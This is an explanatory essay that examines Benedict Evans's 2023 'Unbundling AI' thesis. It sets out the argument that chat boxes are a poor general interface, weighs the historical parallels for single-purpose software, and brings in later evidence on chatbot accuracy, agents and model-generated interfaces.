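# Benedict Evans's "Unbundling AI" and the chatbot as a product

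## What is "Unbundling AI" and what does it claim?

*Unbundling AI* is an essay about the chatbot as a product, published by the technology analyst Benedict Evans on 5 October 2023, about ten months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. A chatbot lets people type or speak to a large language model (LLM) and read or hear its reply. An LLM is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce a probable continuation or answer to whatever the user gives it. Evans asks whether a box that accepts any question is a good way to use an LLM. He thinks it probably isn't for many tasks, and that people will do better with tools that are made for one job and use an LLM in the background. "Unbundling" is his word for moving a task out of the general tool and into its own product.

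Evans began as an equity analyst and then held strategy jobs at Orange, Channel 4 and NBC Universal, according to the Computer History Museum's *Benedict Evans*. Mosaic Ventures' *Unbundling AI*, a reprint of the essay, notes that he was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm where he spent six years, before he moved back to London, where he is now an independent analyst. His home page, *What matters in tech?*, says his weekly newsletter goes to close to 200,000 people. He also produces a long slide presentation on the industry twice a year, and the newest listed in *Presentations* is "AI Questions", from November 2026. In the 2023 essay, Evans argues from the history of software and from his own attempts to get something useful out of ChatGPT, without any survey or usage data.

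### Who makes the buttons

The essay opens with a remark by Bill Gates about the late 1970s. Most people who used a computer then used a command line, an interface in which the user types instructions and has to know already which instructions the machine accepts. At Xerox PARC, a research centre in Palo Alto, Gates saw a graphical user interface (GUI), with buttons, menus and windows that show the user what can be done. He realised that this could change who was able to use a computer at all, since nobody would need to learn the commands. (Gates, in *The Age of AI has Begun*, puts the demonstration in 1980 and credits it to the programmer Charles Simonyi. Nothing in the argument hangs on the date.)

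With a GUI, users can only do what a programmer has built a button for. If no programmer included a function that sorts a bank statement into monthly spending on food, the user must wait for a new version or buy another program. An LLM might lift that limit, because the user can describe the job in a sentence. As Evans puts it, "one piece of software could become any tool." Most of the essay is about what stands between that possibility and a product that people find useful.

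### Why Alexa stalled

The industry had already tried once to build a machine that people could ask for anything. Evans thinks Amazon's Alexa and the voice assistants that followed it mostly ended up as voice-controlled speakers, clocks and light switches. He argues that they had only half of what they needed. Machine learning, in which a program works out patterns from examples instead of following rules that people write, had made speech recognition good enough for the machine to turn whatever a user said into text and guess at the request. But the assistants could handle only 10 or 20 or 50 kinds of request, and people had built each of those by hand. Alexa could give cricket scores, for example, only because someone at Amazon had made a cricket scores module.

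Amazon's own engineers described much the same arrangement in *Just ASK* (2017), a paper on the kit for adding new abilities ("skills") to Alexa. A developer first defines a schema, which lists the requests the skill can handle and the blanks, such as a date or a city, that the user's words must fill. Alexa turns the speech into text, matches the text to one of the listed requests, fills in the blanks and passes the result to the developer's code. It can't handle a request that fits no schema. The paper also shows that Evans was wrong on one detail. Amazon opened the kit to outside developers, so staff at the big companies were not the only people building skills by hand.

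Evans had already considered those outside developers in *Voice and the uncanny valley of AI*, a February 2017 essay that compared a voice request to filling in a dialogue box. The voice part might work perfectly, but somebody still has to build the box. By his rhetorical figures, an army of developers might take an assistant from answering 0.1% of possible questions to answering 1%, which would still leave 99% unanswered. The expanded assistant might even be worse to use. Evans suspected that the usability of a voice interface followed a U-shaped curve as functions were added. One command is great and ten are probably fine, but with 50 or 100 the user can no longer remember the list and still can't ask for whatever comes to mind. The interface gets easier to use again only when the machine can answer almost everything.

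Some early assessments of Alexa were less harsh than the later verdict, which drew on several more years of evidence. In *What would Alexa do?*, O'Reilly (2016) ranked Alexa with the Mac, the World Wide Web and the iPhone as a product that changed what people expect of an interface. Evans, in the 2017 essay, credited Alexa with making clear to people what they could and could not ask.

Between the two essays, LLMs seemed to supply the missing half, a way for the answers to scale along with the questions. Instead of writing a module for each topic, developers give the model a huge sample of text and it learns the patterns. Evans adds that an LLM is "in some senses a reasoning engine", so it can also handle material from outside its training data. His example is a British news story from the week he was writing, which ChatGPT handled by reading some news sites. He still qualifies his claim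 that the Alexa problem is solved, using the word "theoretically" twice in that sentence.

Amazon's later experience suggests the caution was right, though for a reason Evans did not give. When Amazon rebuilt its assistant around LLMs as Alexa+, in February 2025, it explained that the models converse well but do not by themselves support APIs, the interfaces through which one program gives instructions to another. An assistant can describe a restaurant using only text, but it needs a connection to the booking system to reserve a table. Amazon's engineers therefore built a layer linking the models to tens of thousands of services and devices through "experts", Amazon's name for groups of systems, APIs and instructions. For companies with no suitable API, they had the assistant use the company's website as a person would. This last method reduces the amount of software that has to be built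 by hand, and the product did reach the public. Hively (2026), in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*, reported that by October 2026 every Prime member could use Alexa+ free on Echo devices, tablets, the app and the web. LLMs let Alexa answer questions it could not answer before, but people still had to build much of the software it needed to carry out tasks.

### Two problems, and the one Evans thinks may be bigger

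Even if a machine will try to answer any question, Evans sees two remaining difficulties, which he calls a science problem and a product problem.

The science problem is that an LLM's answer may be wrong, because the model produces what is probable, which is not necessarily true. When Evans asked ChatGPT for his biography, it gave the right kind of university and the right kind of jobs, which doesn't help anyone who wants to know where he studied. How much this matters depends on the use. The same biography would work for a character in a novel, where there is no wrong answer, or as a first draft for Evans, who can spot the mistakes faster than he can write a biography from scratch. He compares the model to an intern who can write a hundred drafts, all of which need checking. In October 2023, he found experts openly disagreeing about whether researchers could fix or at least manage the errors,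 and he did not try to settle the question.

The product problem is that people often come to a computer with a job to do, and a prose answer may not get it done even if it is correct. Evans says this "might be the bigger problem" and gives several reasons, including the difficulty of knowing what to type and the lack of anything on the screen that the user can edit. These reasons are linked by his suspicion that asking a question and getting an answer is a narrow interface, even though it looks like the most general one possible.

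Evans treats the chatbot's errors and its interface as separate problems. He says that language might be the wrong interface even for someone talking to an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities), and even if the answer was right. More accurate models would weaken an argument based on errors, but a high score on a test of knowledge or reasoning does not count against his argument about the product. That argument is somewhat hard to test, because the evidence has to come from what people do with these products and which ones they keep using.

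### The argument before ChatGPT

Evans had been making a version of this case for seven years. In March 2016, technology companies were briefly excited about "bots" that would take orders and answer customers inside messaging apps. That month, Evans's *Chat bots, conversation and AI as an interface* pointed out that such bots seem more capable than they are. Because a bot replies in ordinary language, the user takes it for something like HAL 9000, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It then breaks when the user asks for something its makers did not foresee.

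He illustrated this with two assistants of the time. Google Now showed information on a phone's screen only when it had something to offer. Apple's Siri invited any question and responded with canned jokes or a list of things to ask when it couldn't answer. Evans wrote that the intelligence behind the two might be identical, "but you see Siri failing." He particularly criticized the list, because a screen listing what people can say is a command line's help page, which GUIs were meant to make unnecessary.

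He therefore concluded that, for the time being, a bot would probably work best on something very specific, where users know what they can ask and won't ask for anything else. He had doubts about chat even there. If a shop's bot offers a choice of two colours, the customer could type "red" or "green", or the shop could just show two buttons. If it takes longer to work out how to phrase a request than to drag a meeting to a new slot in the calendar, the assistant has made things worse. He did see the appeal of telling a shop, in one message, to cancel the shirt and swap the grey bag for a green one, but he didn't think this meant everything should work that way.

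LLMs disproved one premise of all this, that no machine could answer open questions. In 2017 Evans had written that a machine with that ability would be general AI, almost by definition, and that it was decades away. ChatGPT appeared less than six years later. Evans still wrote of AGI in 2023 as something that did not exist, so the definition seems to have been wrong, not the forecast. The 2016 advice was to keep a bot to a narrow domain, mainly because it broke outside one, but ChatGPT will attempt nearly any topic. The old worry about breakage remains only as the science problem.

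Two other premises still held. First, people facing an empty text box have to think of something to ask for. In 2016 they had to work out which few requests a chatbot could handle, and by 2023 they had to decide what to ask one that would attempt anything, which is not obviously easier. Second, some tasks are poorly suited to conversation, however intelligent the listener is. Someone rebooking a flight wants to see the options laid out rather than hear them read over the phone, even by a competent person.

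In 2023 Evans made roughly the same recommendation he had made in 2016, even though its main premise no longer held. A reader might fairly find that suspicious, but he had already published his second argument in 2017. The flight example comes from that year's essay, which said explicitly that voice would be the wrong interface for some tasks even with a real HAL 9000.

### The thesis in steps

Put in order, and at the strength Evans gives each part, the argument of the 2023 essay runs as follows.

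1. An LLM can, in theory, take any question and produce an answer, without anyone building the answer by hand.
2. The answer may be wrong. For some uses this is fatal, and for others it hardly matters.
3. Even a right answer may not be the way to reach the user's aim, because question and answer might suit only some kinds of work.
4. For a particular task, people come to want controls and suggestions specific to that task, and at some point these amount to a separate product.
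5. In a lot of cases, therefore, the general system will "probably be abstracted into single purpose UIs", meaning user interfaces made for one job, even if there is not much to those interfaces beyond the model.

Only the fourth step needs historical evidence, which Evans takes from spreadsheets, Unix commands and the small companies that had begun to build their own interfaces around ChatGPT. He leaves open whether the underlying models will be few and very large or many and cheap, and he doesn't think the answer changes the conclusion.

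By October 2023, Evans already thought ChatGPT was very useful for writing code, brainstorming marketing ideas and producing rough drafts, so his argument is not that LLMs are useless. In the interview transcript Farnam Street's *Benedict Evans*, he calls AI the biggest thing since the iPhone, but also *only* the biggest thing since the iPhone, which is a more modest claim than comparing it to electricity.

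Evans also does not say that chatbots will disappear. He limits his claim to "a lot of cases" and expects question and answer to suit some tasks well. He admits that part of his objection may be "legacy thinking", the habit of judging a new tool by how well it fits the old way of working. He has also described what would prove him wrong. General-purpose computers replaced typewriters and calculators, but through separate programs, and few people use Excel as a word processor. In a later essay, *Building AI products*, Evans wrote that LLMs might break that pattern by taking over every layer up to the one the user interacts with, which would leave no room for products built on top. He did not think they could do that yet.

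## Why does Evans think a chat box is a poor general interface?

Evans complains that the chat box makes a guess look like a fact, gives the user no idea what to ask, replaces work that builds up on the screen with separate replies, and brings back the command line. These complaints have become outdated at different rates since 2023 because only some depend much on how good the models are.

### A guess that looks like an answer

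A search engine returns ten blue links, which Evans takes to mean "it might be one of these - see what you think", while a chatbot returns three paragraphs of clean prose. The grammar is perfect even when the facts are wrong, so the reader loses one of the usual signs of a careless source. Evans doubts that footnotes and "be careful" notices make up for this. ChatGPT's biography of him named the wrong university, but one of the right kind, so a reader who didn't know him had no reason to suspect the error.

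In June 2024, Evans asked ChatGPT to explain India's buggy online visa application, which he had just spent an hour on and so knew well enough to check the reply. Most of the points in it were partly or completely wrong. Evans called the test unfair, since LLMs don't look up exact facts, but relevant, since nothing on the screen indicated that he had asked a bad question. He also cited a Deloitte survey suggesting that people who have used these systems are more likely to be misled by their apparent certainty.

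Evans developed this argument in two essays from early 2025. In *Are better models better?*, he asked ChatGPT how many people worked as elevator operators in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982, and an answer is either right or wrong, unlike a draft email, which can be better or worse. ChatGPT got it wrong unaided, again when he pointed it to the census, and again when he supplied the document and explained where to look. He was most bothered that he could not have spotted the error without doing the work himself.

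In *The Deep Research problem*, Evans checked a sample report from OpenAI's product page for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. The report gave iPhones 69% of the Japanese smartphone market. Evans traced one of its two sources to a survey that put iPhones at 36%, and a Japanese regulator's survey put them at about 47%. He wrote that raising the accuracy of a table of such figures from 85% to 91% would not help him, because he would still have to check every number.

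Some arithmetic supports him. If a table has 50 figures and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole table has only about a 60% chance of being right. At 99.9% per figure, that rises to 95%. But this also shows that accuracy isn't all or nothing. Once errors are rare enough, checking isn't worth the trouble, as with a good human assistant, and Evans had allowed in the January essay that a model right 99.99% of the time might be good enough.

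Models have improved a lot on Evans's biography test. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked a range of models for "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the answers himself. Thirteen models made no errors, though Gemini 3 Pro, then a leading model, invented a research post at McGill. Some of the error-free scores may reflect caution more than knowledge, since the shortest answer came from an error-free model and the longest from the least accurate one. Monperrus queried the models through their APIs, not through the chat products that people use.

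Web search helps with harder questions, but unevenly. *HalluHard* (2026) is a deliberately difficult test built on 950 conversations about law, medicine, research and coding. Claude Opus 4.5 made things up in 60% of cases without web search and in just over 30% with it. On the research questions, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, search cut the rate of wrong references from 38.6% to 7%. The rate of claims that the cited source did not support fell by a smaller proportion, from 83.9% to 29.5%. With search, a footnote is therefore much more likely to lead to a real document, but that document may not support the sentence. For Evans's purposes this is arguably worse than a dead link, because a dead link makes the reader suspicious.

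Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in those tests. The closest recent match to the visa question is a study of voting advice from October 2026, which NPR reported and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarised. Researchers put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and found that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could have misled someone, for instance into missing a deadline. The rate ranged from about one in ten for ChatGPT to one in three for Claude, though OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Chatbots can also give wrong answers when the right information is online. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave false claims even after it had published corrections.

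The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but answers that were mostly wrong in 2024 are now wrong about one time in seven. That is a big improvement, but users still can't tell which answers are wrong. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that references can even increase misplaced trust, because readers assume someone has already checked the answer. They add that challenging an answer takes prompting skill and may not change much.

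Their paper argues from other people's research rather than from an experiment. One remedy it suggests, giving several answers where several are defensible, would work in a chatbot. Evans had raised a similar idea in 2023. He also reported that Claude, given the elevator question, declined to answer and said it would probably hallucinate. Chatbots can therefore express doubt, and the complaint is about how companies have chosen to build them. That complaint lends little support to unbundling, since a single-purpose tool that displays one figure can hide its uncertainty just as well.

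### The empty box

A first-time spreadsheet user sees an infinite grid that could do almost anything and has to think of a use for it. Evans calls this the "blank canvas" challenge. He thinks an empty prompt is harder, because it offers even less structure than a grid. Excel now opens with suggestions, and by late 2023 ChatGPT did too.

Amelia Wattenberger, a designer and developer, made the same complaint in *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future*, using the idea of an affordance, a visible feature that shows people how to use something. A glove is shaped like a hand, and the wearer can tell from its material what it protects against, but a chat box looks the same as a login form. People can learn which prompts work, but each person has to learn separately what a designer could have built into the product once. Wattenberger's own writing tool had controls for the type of text, the writer, the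 tone and the writer's inspirations.

Psychologists make a related distinction between recognition and recall. Recognizing an option in a menu takes less effort than recalling it from memory, and *The Keyhole Effect* (2026) argues that chat requires recall. It cites a 2022 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which people did the same tasks with a chatbot and with menus, and found the chatbot more mentally demanding. That chatbot almost certainly predates ChatGPT. Such experiments are also limited to tasks for which somebody has already made a menu.

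The best reply to Evans is that no designer can draw screens in advance for everything a general assistant could produce. *The return to text interfaces will be temporary* gives the examples of a booked flight, an edited essay and a set of restaurants on a map. A text box accepts requests that nobody predicted, an advantage over buttons that Evans himself described at the start of his essay. But the article's author defends the text box only as a stopgap and expects models to generate more suitable interfaces. Ghosh and colleagues, who dislike the dominance of chat, also accept that it helps some people with disabilities, language learners and others who struggle with conventional software.

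Some of the difficulty is the "legacy thinking" that Evans admits to, such as using ChatGPT as if it were Google. The problem should therefore shrink as people change their work to suit the tool, although he doesn't say by how much.

Software can also start the conversation, so the user doesn't face an empty box. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) describes a system that questions the user and builds the prompt from the answers. Brain recordings suggested a lower mental load than in ordinary chat for three of the four participants, though that is thin evidence. Evans's objection now applies best to familiar, repeated tasks, where each user has to work out what a designer could have settled once for everyone.

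### Asking again and again

In a spreadsheet or a photo editor (Evans stresses the word "editor"), users can see what they have made, how far they have got and what the last change did. With a chatbot, the user writes a prompt, presses GO and waits for the result. If the tree in the picture is wrong, the user asks for a different one and presses GO again. Evans compares this to Battleship, the game in which players call out squares on a grid they can't see and wait to hear whether they have hit anything.

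Wattenberger demonstrated the problem with a paragraph from Thoreau's *Walden*. She asked ChatGPT to improve it and then to make the language more active, and each time got back a whole new paragraph. To see what had changed, she had to scroll between the versions and compare them line by line. Ghosh and colleagues add a drawback that Evans doesn't mention. A chatbot tends to compress the steps into a single response, while a spreadsheet's formulas show the assumptions behind a result.

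In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed measurements of people doing long work in a chat window. They paid finance professionals $75 an hour, for up to 10 hours, to value a fictional tyre manufacturer in merger talks. Participants could use GPT-4o as much or as little as they wanted. Experts graded the reports on 101 subtasks. The 34 people in the final sample wrote prompts averaging 34 words and received replies averaging 404 words.

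The researchers then used the transcripts to estimate intrinsic load, which is the difficulty of the task itself, and extraneous load, which is the avoidable effort caused by how information is presented, for example when a reply discusses a part of the valuation that the user wasn't working on. Their main analysis covered 1,178 observations, each pairing one person with one subtask. Grades averaged 2.66 out of 5. They were 0.32 to 0.35 points higher for each standard deviation of extra AI-generated material in the report, but 0.47 to 0.49 points lower for each standard deviation of extraneous load and only about 0.15 points lower for each standard deviation of intrinsic load. The drop linked to extraneous load was 0.61 points among less experienced professionals and 0.22 among more experienced ones, though the latter was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

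Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, used this study in *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces*, a March 2026 post on the newsletter One Useful Thing, and concluded that the interface, rather than the work, seemed to be the obstacle. The study doesn't fully support that conclusion. Lepine and colleagues observed people without assigning them to different conditions, so a user's own confusion could have caused both a messy conversation and a weak report. Nobody did the valuation without a chatbot for comparison, and the load figures are estimates from text.

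Poor work was most closely linked to the model switching to another subtask, and a company could presumably train the model not to do this without changing the chat window. GPT-4o is also obsolete, though Mollick doubts that much has changed, since newer models still produce long blocks of text. It is also unclear who suffers most. Bergenholtz, Vuculescu and colleagues found in *The Impact of Generative AI on Student Performance in Business Schools* that weak students did better in exams with a chatbot, while strong students did worse because they struggled to process so much output.

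Newer products have changed the arrangement Evans described. In Anthropic's Claude Design, users can edit a generated design directly on a canvas. Agents, which are models that use tools and files to carry out a task over many steps, go further. Mollick used his phone to ask Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, whether a graph in one of his presentations was up to date. The agent opened the file and searched his computer for newer data. A website blocked one download, but when Mollick supplied a link to a more recent paper, the agent cut out the new graph and put it in the slide. A journalist at Fortune (2026) spent a month using Dispatch, the feature that connects the phone to the desktop, for smaller jobs such as finding a lost file.

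In these cases, the presentation stays on the user's computer, where he can open it and fix it by hand. He still gives instructions through chat, waits and inspects the result, but the work itself is kept outside the chat. This meets much of Evans's objection, but it does so by adding the editor that Evans said was missing.

Interfaces that the model generates on the spot are more of a problem for Evans's argument. Claude can now make interactive charts inside a conversation and change them as the user asks follow-up questions. Mollick expects this to spread, with the AI producing whatever interface suits the moment. If he is right, people will get buttons without a company having to build a product around them. A likely drawback is that an interface that changes with every request gives people little to learn, and people get quick with software partly because the buttons stay in the same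 place. The design studio Big Medium welcomed Mollick's idea but said such interfaces would need designers more than ever.

### Prompts as commands

In 2023, people who knew how to get good advertising copy from ChatGPT first told it to imagine it was an ambitious executive at an ad agency. Evans thought that if a system needed a manual of such tricks, people were no longer using it in natural language. Users were saving files of prompts and trying to remember what had worked last week, as they once had with commands. He expected AI enthusiasts to answer his visa example by saying he was "holding it wrong". He replied that consumer computing has spread for 50 years by adapting to its users, not by teaching them command lines.

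Simple requests now need very little prompting skill. 13 models answered Monperrus's four-word prompt without an error. Clumsy prompting did not cause every failure either, since Evans told ChatGPT exactly where to find the elevator figure and it still gave the wrong number.

Longer work is different. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (November 2026) found that how a prompt presents a task can substantially affect performance on reasoning problems and questions about long documents. In the finance study, grades were higher when people's prompts covered closely related subtasks together, and lower when they jumped to a subtask without having recently covered the steps it depended on.

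Writing a good prompt sounds more like briefing a colleague than learning commands. An LLM doesn't need the exact syntax that a command line does, and it will accept spelling mistakes, half-sentences and a change of mind. But a mistyped command produces an error message, while a badly organised prompt produces a fluent answer that is somewhat worse than it could have been, and the user never finds out. The command-line comparison overstates how much people have to memorise and leaves out this lack of feedback.

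### Would a human-level AI fix it?

Evans thinks the empty box and the lack of a process might remain problems even with an AGI, because neither comes from a shortage of intelligence. Even with a perfect machine, users would still have to think of the question themselves, and they couldn't work on the reply they got.

Evans compares the chat box to pen computing. People write with pens, so for decades the industry assumed that they would want to write on computers once the hardware was good enough. The iPad now has a stylus that Evans considers technically flawless, but few people use it for email. He raises the possibility that expecting to talk to computers because we talk to people is the same mistake. Designers call this skeuomorphism, which means making a new thing imitate an old one.

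The pen analogy is weaker than it looks, because a user with a stylus still has to write the email. An assistant that understands the request can write the email itself, so it matters much less whether talking is slower than typing. The pen's failure shows that a familiar way of using a computer can be perfected and still go unused, but it is limited evidence about what happens when users hand over the whole task.

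Someone hiring an architect doesn't need to know what to ask, because a good architect will ask about the site, the budget and how the family lives. Similarly, the empty box should become less of a problem as models get better at asking questions. Evans's own U-shaped curve from 2017 supports the same conclusion.

An architect shows a client drawings instead of describing the house in paragraphs. The client marks them up, and often discovers what he wants by seeing what he dislikes. They would still need the drawings if either of them were more intelligent. But the same client is happy for an accountant to send him a finished tax return, and doesn't want to watch it being prepared. So Evans is probably right about work in which people find out what they want by making it, and wrong about work that they simply want done.

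Even where Evans is right, this counts only against text-only replies, because a single general assistant could produce the drawings itself. To show that the drawings will come from separate products, he has to rely on the history of software.

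## How does unbundling work, and do the earlier cases support it?

Evans claims that people have historically started a task in a general tool and later moved it to a product made for that task. He gave this only a few lines in 2023. He explained the mechanism properly in a September 2026 essay, *AI, tools and transformation*, which places a company's software on a spectrum from improvised to institutionalised.

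### From a shared folder to a product

When a company's official software can't do a job, an employee improvises with a spreadsheet, some email and a shared folder. Often that is enough. But some jobs keep coming back, more people start doing them in the same way, and eventually they involve enough money and risk that the company needs security, maintenance, a record of who changed what, and someone to answer for mistakes. The people doing the work also want controls that a blank spreadsheet doesn't have. Somebody then has to notice the problem, work out the right way to do the job and get everyone to adopt it. Evans compares this to paving a desire path, a track people have worn across the grass where there was no pavement.

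In *12 July 2026*, an issue of his newsletter, Evans gives the example of frame.io, a company he looked at about a decade earlier. A video project might have half a dozen professionals, plus 50 people in four companies who need to see the footage and mark up a frame or two. They used to manage with Dropbox and Vimeo links, Google Sheets and email threads, and frame.io put all of that in one place. Any of the 50 might have thought that somebody should build this, but it is much less obvious which of them could have got the other 49 to use it.

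In Stratechery's *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (2026), Evans adds that a button shows what the software can do and also records somebody's decision about what the steps should be. He estimates that the typical big American company has 350 to 450 separate subscription apps, each doing something that staff could in theory do in Excel, email or a big general system. Carta, which he values at $4 billion, manages what he calls one spreadsheet for the finance chief.

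Evans's 2023 argument was about an individual user who wants better controls. By 2026, most of the pressure for separate products comes from colleagues, auditors and regulators. That is a stronger reason to expect separate products, but it applies mainly at work, since someone planning a holiday doesn't have to meet compliance requirements. For consumers, Evans's case still depends on the older claim that task-specific controls are worth having for their own sake.

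### What each parallel is worth

Evans wrote in 2023 that "every Unix function became a company." Unix is an operating system whose users traditionally type the names of small programs that each do one job. He doesn't name any of the companies, but Dropbox fits, because Unix users could already keep folders matched across machines with a command called rsync. Dropbox shows that people will pay for something experts can do for free. But "every" is an exaggeration. The command that counts the words in a file is still just a command, and nobody seems to have counted the functions that never became companies. The same goes for his claim that every template on Excel's opening screen is a company.

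Invoicing is a better example because Excel and QuickBooks can both handle it. A small business could manage its invoices in Excel with lookup formulas and nested IF statements, but many buy QuickBooks anyway. So customers can choose a specialized product even when a general tool is capable of the job. But Excel users have to write and maintain the formulas themselves, while an LLM will write them on request. Avoiding that work was part of the reason to buy QuickBooks, and it is now a weaker reason.

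Evans also points out that software companies turned typed commands into buttons, and he expects the same to happen to saved prompts. This is good evidence that people prefer buttons, but weaker evidence for separate products, because many of the buttons ended up inside the general system. For example, someone who once typed a command to copy a file now drags an icon, and the operating system still does the copying.

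Evans's parallel from cloud computing is about who sells the product. A legal software company might rent translation from Google and sentiment analysis from Amazon, then add the workflow, the sales force and the knowledge of what lawyers need. It didn't worry that Amazon would compete with it. In the Stratechery interview he gives a real example, Everlaw, which helps lawyers search the documents in a lawsuit and which his old firm backed. He says no lawyer is going to buy access to Amazon's sentiment analysis directly. That is surely right about Amazon, but lawyers already use OpenAI's and Anthropic's own products, and Amazon's cloud business had no such product. Evans recognised this difference in 2023, when he wrote that LLMs might reach much further towards the user than earlier models had.

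In the June 2024 essay, Evans used the electric motor to argue that a general-purpose technology reaches people as particular uses. People buy drills, washing machines and blenders rather than motors. But the comparison is imperfect, because software can come fairly close to taking on a new use when someone asks, and a motor can't.

The smartphone is a closer comparison to the chatbot, and it seems to be a counterexample to unbundling because it absorbed the music player, the calculator and the voice recorder. Evans answers, as he does for the PC and the typewriter, that each function survived as its own piece of software. This supports his claim about interfaces, but the makers of the gadgets still lost their separate products.

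Evans's December 2020 presentation, "The Great Unbundling", shares a word with the 2023 essay but provides no evidence for it, because the presentation is about industries rather than a task leaving a general tool. Donnelly, in *The great unbundling*, describes its subject as the unbundling of retail, e-commerce, advertising and TV. On chiefmartec's *The Martech Show Episode #11* (2021), Evans gave the example of a consumer-goods company that used to buy advertisements and send trucks to shops. People's ways of discovering a product are now separate from their ways of receiving it, and the company has to consider its budgets for rent, advertising, delivery and returns together. Evans uses a related sense of unbundling in the Stratechery interview. He says the internet separated newspapers from the printing and trucking that had been their real business, and wonders whether LLMs could do the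 same to companies that rely on a building full of people doing dull work.

### Three ways to package a model

The June 2024 essay also sorts AI products into three kinds. The general chatbot takes any question. A narrow tool puts its own controls around the model, so that users can see what the tool is for. The advertising group WPP, for example, had built an internal dashboard that let staff steer the model towards a brand's tone of voice or a target group of customers. Users can sensibly ask such a tool for 50 ideas for selling a product, and they won't be tempted to ask it about appendicitis. In the third kind, the model works inside some other feature, and the user never sees a prompt or learns that AI is involved. Evans says this is how software companies absorbed most of the previous wave of machine learning.

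Only the narrow tool is unbundling in the ordinary sense, and WPP built its own without selling it to anyone. The hidden feature often does the opposite by adding a function to a product like Excel or Photoshop. Evans expects established companies to add such features first, then start-ups to take tasks away from those companies' products, and eventually someone to build products that make no sense without the new technology. Instagram, for example, was built around the phone's camera, whereas Flickr had an iPhone app. Established companies can also build single-purpose interfaces, so Evans's prediction that people will use LLMs through them could come true even if few new companies succeed.

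### Who is the thin wrapper?

By late 2023, hundreds and perhaps thousands of small companies had put their own interface on a model from OpenAI. Critics called these products thin wrappers, meaning that OpenAI or anyone else could copy them in a week. Evans agreed that a company with only an interface and a connection to someone else's model probably has little protection from competitors. But he thought the same criticism would apply to every technology company, because they all wrap something. Snap stores its files on Google's cloud, and nobody calls it a thin wrapper. In *5 October 2025* he extended this argument to Tinder, Uber and LinkedIn, which are "just databases" in the same dismissive sense but are valuable because they found something new to do with a database.

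In *How will OpenAI compete?*, from February 2026, Evans applies the insult "thin wrapper" to OpenAI's own ChatGPT app, which is an input box and an output box around a model. About half a dozen organisations have models of similar quality. He compares the app to a web browser. A company can improve the engine that draws the pages, but the browser around it is hard to make distinctive, and he thinks the last successful ideas were tabs and merging the search box with the address bar. Microsoft won the first browser war through distribution, but this didn't matter much because other companies built the products people cared about.

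The comparison is a good argument against the idea that OpenAI has a safe lead. It is weaker support for the small companies' prospects, because even if both products are easy to copy, the one with hundreds of millions of users is in the better position. The database analogy has the same weakness as the cloud one. Database companies didn't compete with the dating services that used their software, whereas OpenAI competes directly for many of the tasks its customers' products perform.

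### Traffic in both directions

Specialised products have taken over invoices, customer lists and much else from Excel, but it is still everywhere. Evans says that plenty of departments of 50 or 100 people run on a spreadsheet built by someone who left years ago. He also likes to quote a consultant who spent half his jobs moving clients from Excel to a database and the other half moving them back. In 2023 he used the anecdote to introduce the claim that every template is a company, but it doesn't support that claim, because equal movement in both directions means there is no drift towards specialised tools. By 2026 he was using it to illustrate a continuous flow of bundling and unbundling, which it does support.

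That is more accurate but harder to refute. Bloomberg reported that Starbucks planned to replace some Microsoft and IBM software with programs it would build itself using AI, and Evans responded that companies had gone back and forth on this since the 1980s. At the end of September 2025, OpenAI released its video generator Sora as a separate app, which Evans took as evidence that it was foolish to think a chatbot could be a universal interface. In July 2026, OpenAI combined chat, an office agent called Work and the coding agent Codex in one ChatGPT desktop app, and Evans called the result chaotic. He had some grounds, since Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2026) quoted an OpenAI help page explaining that Work conversations held in the cloud would not appear in the desktop version. But the theory gained support from the separate app without losing any from the combined app's failings.

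Almost any outcome would fit the claim that tasks move both ways, but Evans's conditions rule out more. If frequency, sharing and risk push tasks into dedicated software, we wouldn't expect large companies to run payroll or regulated record-keeping from a general chatbot for years. It would also count against him if the typical company's 350 to 450 apps fell to 50 as its staff used AI more. A fall caused by mergers between software companies wouldn't be much evidence either way, and neither would Starbucks's home-made programs, since they would still be built for particular jobs.

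### Software on demand

All the earlier cases come from a time when software was expensive to write. The strongest objection to Evans is that a model can now do a task itself or write a program for it in minutes, so nobody needs to buy a separate product.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a clear example. Dubach writes in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy built an app that took a photo of a restaurant menu, read the text, generated a picture of each dish and laid out a new menu. He then found he could give Google's Gemini the photo and a one-sentence instruction and get back the same menu with the pictures on it, so the app's code was unnecessary. In a later remark quoted in Willison (2026), *9th June 2026*, Karpathy described asking a model for "bespoke single-use apps", including a full dashboard for one project.

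Investors took the idea seriously. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Will AI Eat SaaS for Lunch?*, a February 2026 article by Citrini Research set off a sell-off that removed nearly $1 trillion from the value of subscription software companies within days. The sell-off reflected shareholders' fears rather than customers' behavior. In *AI Agents Are Starting To Eat SaaS (Really)*, Fabisevich (2026) thinks AI agents have begun to replace this software, but concedes that it is too early to see a trend.

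Evans gives three replies in the September essay. First, most people are not tool-builders. A great divorce lawyer spends the day thinking about cases and clients, and doesn't wonder what better legal software would do. Second, the hard part has always been finding the problem and the right way to solve it, rather than writing the code. Many successful software companies came after half a dozen failed ones that had got the problem or the solution wrong. Third, a process may involve 500 people in five departments under four sets of regulations, so one employee with a clever idea about paying suppliers can't change how everyone else does it. The company will also want audit and accountability before it tries the idea.

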